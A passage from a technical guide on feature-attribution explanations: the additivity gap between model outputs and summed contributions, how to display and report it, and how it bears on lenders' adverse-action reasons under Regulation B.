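Higher trust, which many studies treat as a success, is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little to begin with. Suppose a classifier is right 76% of the time and a user expects it to be right 90% of the time. If a poor explanation lowers that expectation to 80%, the user trusts the classifier less, but their estimate improves from 14 percentage points too high to 4. The same 10-point drop would make a user who started at 70% less accurate, moving their estimate from 6 points too low to 16.

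Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment shows both effects in people's behaviour. For the classifier that was right 76% of the time, participants changed their answers at these rates, as shares of their opportunities:

| Change of answer | Influential words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the classifier's correct label | 27% | 19% | 33% |
| To the classifier's wrong label | 12% | 13% | 11% |
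| Away from the classifier's wrong label, to the correct one | 9% | 19% | 5% |

With random words, people were more willing to reject the classifier's mistakes but less willing to accept its good advice. Their average trust of 2.2 doesn't show which effect mattered more. That depends on how often the classifier is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

It also matters whether people lose trust in the explanation or in the prediction. In the insurance example, the gap was a reason to doubt the contributions but not the price. A customer who wanted to know why the premium was high should have trusted the explanation less, but should not have concluded that the insurer had miscalculated the premium.

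The two kinds of trust are harder to separate when the explanation is someone's main reason for believing the model. A doctor might accept a risk score because the contributions make medical sense. If those contributions leave a third of the score unexplained, the doctor has less reason to accept it and should give more weight to other evidence, such as how accurate the model has been for similar patients. The law students had an even stronger reason for distrust, because the bail model used race and gender. Nearly all of them rejected it once they saw this, and the 88% who trusted it after seeing the third explanation had been misled.

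A direct test of the additivity gap would vary how much of the output the contributions explain, for example 100%, 90% or 60%, while keeping the model, the prediction and the chart the same. Some participants would see the remainder as a labelled amount, and others would have to work it out. The model would need to make some mistakes, which the wine system did not, so that researchers could see whether people relied on it less when it was wrong and not just less overall. Participants would also need to rate the explanation and the prediction separately, since a gap gives them a reason to doubt the explanation but not necessarily the prediction.

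## Reporting and displaying what is unexplained

With no direct experiments to go on, the case for each display choice rests mostly on arithmetic. The insurer's first explanation makes a convenient example, because £20 of its £100 was missing. Suppose the model has twelve features, the baseline value is £400, the predicted premium is £500 and the ten-step run gave these contributions:

| Feature | Contribution |
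|---|---|
| Young driver | +£42 |
| Powerful car | +£30 |
| Postcode | +£18 |
| Low mileage | −£14 |
| Past claims | +£8 |
| Seven smaller features | +£7, +£6, +£5, −£4, −£5, −£6, −£7 |
| Total | +£80 |

### The baseline value and the scale

Without the £400 baseline, a customer can't tell what "+£42" is added to or check the sum. *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, a study of clinical displays, puts the patient's predicted risk and the baseline risk at the top, both in percent. DataRobot's *SHAP Prediction Explanations* also shows the prediction and baseline side by side, and its example divides the difference of 24.4 among the listed features.

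The drawback is that readers have one more number to interpret and may mistake £400 for a minimum price. A label such as "standard driver with no claims: £400" mostly solves this. The label matters because the reasons can change depending on whom the person is compared with. Fiddler, which sells model-monitoring software, gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who gets one set of reasons when compared with applicants from the same region and another when compared with people in the same profession.

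For classifiers, the contributions often add up only in log-odds, a scale that few readers know. A workable compromise is to keep the bars in log-odds and add percentages only for the baseline and the output. A baseline of −3 and an output of 1, for example, convert to 4.7% and 73.1%. If the contributions total 3.5 instead of 4, the rebuilt output is 0.5, or 62.2%, and a caption can give the gap as 62.2% versus 73.1%. Showing percentages on the individual bars would require a new calculation, which is probably worth doing for patients or customers, who are unlikely to understand log-odds.

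The chart also has to end at a number the reader recognises. By default, the Python client in DataRobot's *Prediction Explanations* leaves out adjusted predictions, which differ from the model's own predictions when, for example, they account for exposure, such as the length of an insurance policy. A customer with a six-month policy could then see a chart that ends at the yearly price.

### How many features to list

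A short list is easier to read, and many tools produce one unless the user asks for more. BigQuery ML lists five features by default and DataRobot's client three. The cost is an apparent gap:

f(x) − φ₀ − (sum of the contributions shown) = undisplayed remainder + r

Suppose a tree model has a baseline value of −3 and an output of 1, and its eight contributions are +1.6, +1.1, +0.8, −0.6, +0.5, +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1. They total exactly 4, the difference between the output and the baseline. Google Cloud ranks features by absolute value, so BigQuery would list the first five, which total 3.4. That is 0.6 short, or 15% of the difference, yet the error column would show zero because the error is calculated from all eight contributions. Setting `top_k_features` to more than the number of features returns the whole list.

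Fiddler has a "Top N" control with the same effect. According to its documentation, when the values don't add up, the control has probably filtered out the weaker ones. That is good advice for Shapley values, but Fiddler also offers "zero-reset" and "mean-reset", which change one feature at a time and record how far the prediction moves. As in the delivery example, these contributions generally don't add up, so a user could restore every hidden feature and still find a shortfall.

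A fixed number of features covers more of some predictions than of others. Ignoring signs, the insurer's twelve contributions total £152, and the five largest make up £112 of that, or 74%. An alternative is to list features until the rest make up less than, say, 10% of the total. This takes nine features here, but would take only two for a prediction that depends almost entirely on two. Lists of varying length are awkward to lay out, but the reader knows that each one leaves out less than 10%.

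DataRobot's client can also express strength in symbols, from "+++" for a large positive effect down to "<+" for a very small one. The symbols avoid false precision, but readers can't add them up and so can't detect an additivity gap or an undisplayed remainder.

### Grouping the rest

A plot that doesn't give every feature its own row can show the sum of the remaining contributions in one extra row, so that none are missing from the total. SHAP's beeswarm plot, which draws a dot for each prediction in each feature's row, has ten rows by default. If the model has twelve features, nine get their own rows and the tenth row shows the sum of the other three. SHAP's waterfall plot has a similar row.

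Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, SHAP has let users omit the row for the other features from a beeswarm plot. The R package shapviz has a comparable switch, `show_others`, which is on by default. Omitting the row does little harm in a beeswarm plot, because people use the plot to compare features across many predictions, not to add up the contributions to a single prediction. The dots are also coloured by feature value, and a row that combines several features has no single value to show. In a waterfall plot the row is essential, because without it the bars don't reach the prediction.

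A grouped row can make influential features look negligible. The contributions of the insurer's seven smaller features sum to −£4, the shortest bar on the chart, yet three of them raise the premium by £18 in total and the other four lower it by £22. Splitting the group into "other features that raise the price: +£18" and "other features that lower it: −£22" adds one row and keeps these contributions from canceling out.

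SHAP's bar chart of average absolute contributions has the opposite distortion. Its grouped bar adds up magnitudes, so nothing cancels. Seven features that average £6 each get a bar of £42, which could make the group look like the most important item on the chart.

Groups can also follow the subject matter. The clinical display combines related measurements into one bar. Doctors can hover over the bar to see its individual features, scroll down for more groups, or read every feature's contribution in a table below. Contributions can still cancel within a group such as "kidney function", but the cancellation is easy to find.

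### The gap as its own bar

Here is the insurer's explanation in three versions:

| | Top five only | With the rest grouped | With a separate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline value | £400 | £400 | £400 |
| Five largest contributions | +£84 | +£84 | +£84 |
| Seven other features | | −£4 | −£4 |
| Not attributed to any feature | | | +£20 |
| Total on the chart | £484 | £480 | £500 |
| Shortfall from the £500 premium | £16 | £20 | £0 |

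The shortfall grows from £16 to £20 when the chart becomes more complete, because the hidden −£4 had been offsetting part of the gap. If the seven features had summed to −£20, the shortest version would have appeared to add up exactly.

If the last two items were merged into "everything else: +£16", the list would still add up to the total, but it would suggest to the customer that minor features raised the premium by £16, when the explanation shows them lowering it by £4. Merging would also hide the unexplained £20, the only figure that would prompt somebody to look for the missing surcharge.

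The main reason to show the gap as a separate bar is to keep the missing amount from being assigned to a feature. A separate bar also lets readers compare the gap with the contributions. The £20 gap is larger than all but the two largest contributions, which strongly suggests that the order of the features may be wrong. After the repair, past claims contributed £23 instead of £8, so a four-line version of the first chart would have left out one of the main reasons for the price.

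However, readers may mistake the bar for a feature or for random noise, and reactions to a similar addition were mixed in the experiments with displayed uncertainty. The label "Not attributed to any feature" implies less than "Unexplained: £0", which would suggest that the reader now understands the model, even though a joint effect can be large when the gap is zero.

Showing the gap as a bar makes sense when it is at least as large as the smallest contribution on the chart. For a smaller gap, a caption such as "the contributions match the premium to within 20 pence" is enough. Adding a bar doesn't make a faulty explanation fit to send out. The insurer's analyst needed to see the £20 gap on screen, but the customer needed a repaired explanation.

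The effects from some methods shouldn't be shown as a stack. In the cancer-risk example, the six effects add up to more than three times the risk, so a gap bar would be much larger than any other bar. Separate bars with no total, under the heading "change in risk if this one feature took its healthy value", would present the effects correctly.

### Rescaling to 100%

Percentages are popular because they let people compare predictions in different units. What they do to the gap depends on the denominator:

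| | Pounds | Share of the £100 difference | Share of the contributions' sum (£80) | Share of their absolute sum (£152) | Relative to the largest (£42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young driver | +42 | 42% | 52.5% | 27.6% | 100% |
| Powerful car | +30 | 30% | 37.5% | 19.7% | 71.4% |
| Postcode | +18 | 18% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 42.9% |
| Low mileage | −14 | −14% | −17.5% | −9.2% | −33.3% |
| Past claims | +8 | 8% | 10% | 5.3% | 19.0% |
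| Seven others, net | −4 | −4% | −5% | −2.6% | −9.5% |
| Total | +80 | 80% | 100% | 52.6% | 190.5% |

Only the first set of percentages shows the gap, as the missing 20%. Dividing by the sum of the contributions always gives percentages that total 100%, because the calculation doesn't use the model's prediction. The percentages would be the same if the premium were £480, with no gap, or £700, with a gap of £220. This kind of rescaling also produces very large percentages when contributions nearly cancel, so that +£50 and −£48 become 2,500% and −2,400%.

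Fiddler shows each contribution and, in brackets, its share of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. These shares stay between −100% and 100%, which makes them stable and easy to compare. They add up to 100% only if no contribution is negative, so a total of 52.6% isn't evidence of a gap. Readers can still find any gap by subtraction, because Fiddler also shows the original amounts.

DataRobot measures each feature's overall impact by averaging absolute SHAP values over up to 5,000 training rows, then scales the results so that the top feature is 100%. This scaling is harmless for a ranking over many rows, because the numbers don't have to match a single prediction. Scaling one customer's explanation the same way would remove both the units and the total.

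Stretching £80 of attributions to fill £100 on a chart can't be justified the way FastSHAP's correction can, because that correction makes the estimates more accurate overall. If a chart uses percentages, it should show the gap as a separate percentage of the same denominator.

### The ten-item checklist

In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey proposed a reporting checklist for studies that use additive attributions. They offer it as a proposal to authors and reviewers, not as a standard that the field has adopted. Most of its items bear on the gap in some way:

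| Item | What to report | Bearing on the additivity gap |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and the output explained | Fixes f(x) |
| R2 | Features, grouping and display changes | Discloses rescaling and grouping |
| R3 | Baseline or reference data | Fixes φ₀ |
| R4 | Value function or perturbations | Defines an absent feature |
| R5 | Path or sampling strategy | Gives the number of steps or samples |
| R6 | Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Shows whether the gap should be zero in theory |
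| R7 | Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | Covers expected numerical error |
| R8 | Sanity checks with randomised weights or labels | None |
| R9 | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability | None of the suggested measures is the gap |
| R10 | Known failure modes | Depends on the setting |

R2 is unusually thorough about presentation. It requires authors to state whether they took absolute values of the attributions or normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recoloured them before displaying them. An insurer that rescaled its feature contributions to total 100% would have to disclose the rescaling.

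R7 does not require authors to subtract the contributions from the model's output and report the gap, although one would expect to find that requirement there. It calls instead for the "approximation error budget" and the corresponding number of samples, integration steps or passes through the network. For sampling methods, authors should also report random seeds and, where feasible, variance estimates and convergence diagnostics.

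Sarpong and Commey's two sample reports confirm this reading. For TreeSHAP on a credit model, the entry under R7 is "exact computation; no sampling error". This entry describes the algorithm, but the software has had faults that only the subtraction exposed. For Integrated Gradients on an image classifier, the entry gives an integration error below 1%, found by comparing the results from 200 steps and 2,000 steps.

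Comparing a short run with a long one can miss a large gap. In the insurance case, the contributions total £84.75 with 200 steps and about £84.98 with 2,000. The explanation would easily pass this comparison because the totals differ by less than 0.3%, even though both omit £15 of surcharge.

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey list a completeness check among the ways to evaluate an attribution, but they consider it trivial for methods that have completeness as an axiom. That is true mathematically, but they also caution that an axiom may hold for a method's standard formulation and fail in a particular software implementation, which is a good reason to require the check anyway.

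### A report entry with the measured gap

The gap needs only a few more lines. For the repaired insurance explanation, with invented figures for the test customers, an entry could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Yearly premium in pounds, including the claims surcharge |
| Baseline | Standard driver with no claims, £400 |
| Method | Integrated Gradients, straight line, 320 steps, slope at the end of each step; £15 surcharge added to past claims by hand |
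| This prediction | £500; contributions total £99.84; gap +£0.16, or 0.16% of the £100 difference |
| 1,000 test customers | Signed mean gap +£0.08; absolute gap: median £0.09, 99th percentile £0.30, largest £0.36 |
| Tolerance | £1, the smallest contribution shown to customers, fixed before the run; no customer above it |
| Stability | With 640 steps, no contribution changes by more than £0.11 |
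| Display | Five features listed (+£103.84), seven grouped (+£19 and −£23), no rescaling |

An auditor can recover the total from the amounts in the display row (103.84 + 19 − 23 = 99.84), and so can separate the undisplayed remainder from the gap. Without the note about the surcharge, a manual correction would look like part of the method.

For KernelSHAP, the gap would be zero however poor the estimates were. Readers would therefore have to judge the estimates mainly from the stability row, which would show the spread of each contribution over several random seeds instead of the comparison with 640 steps.

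### How many reasons a refused borrower gets

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, governs the notice a lender in the United States gives when it turns down a loan application. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender must disclose the principal reasons for its decision. There is no set number, but more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". If the lender uses a scoring system, however, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.

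The two instructions conflict when many factors matter about equally. Suppose an applicant falls short of a benchmark by 80 points, spread over eight factors as 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9, 6 and 5. The four largest factors account for 50 points, or 63%. The fifth accounts for only one point less than the fourth, so it is hard to argue that one was a principal reason and the other wasn't. Grouping the rest as "other factors: 30 points" doesn't help, because that is not a specific reason.

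Bankers Compliance's *Regulation B* generally advises lenders to disclose every reason but tells them they may stop at four. The commentary is stricter and allows a lender to stop at four only if the fifth reason was not a principal one.

A lender also has some choice over the benchmark. The CFPB lets it compare an applicant with those who scored at or just above the pass mark, compare with all applicants, or use any other method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 15 for payment history. If people who barely passed averaged 30 and 40, the applicant is 10 points short on income and 25 short on payment history, so payment history ranks first among the reasons. If all applicants averaged 50 and 42, the shortfalls are 30 and 27, and income ranks first. The benchmark acts as the baseline here, and the applicant may not learn which one the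 lender used.

The commentary still contained both instructions in August 2026, although the policy around these notices had changed. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on notices for decisions based on complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Amendments to Regulation B took effect in July 2026, but the changes listed in a law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), concern other matters, such as disparate impact.

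Brevity does less harm in these notices than on a chart because the reasons are listed without amounts, so readers have nothing to add up and see no gap. A lender may write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The lender can keep the full set of contributions and the measured gap in its own records.

The gap can still affect which reasons belong in the notice. If the contributions leave 3 points unattributed, the order of two factors at 11 and 10 is uncertain, and listing both is safer. If they leave 15 points unattributed, the missing amount is larger than any factor on the list and could be a principal reason. It might come from a fixed rule, like the insurer's surcharge. If a lender refuses an application because of an automatic-denial factor, such as a bankruptcy, the CFPB requires the lender to disclose that specific factor, even if the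 attribution method did not assign it a number.
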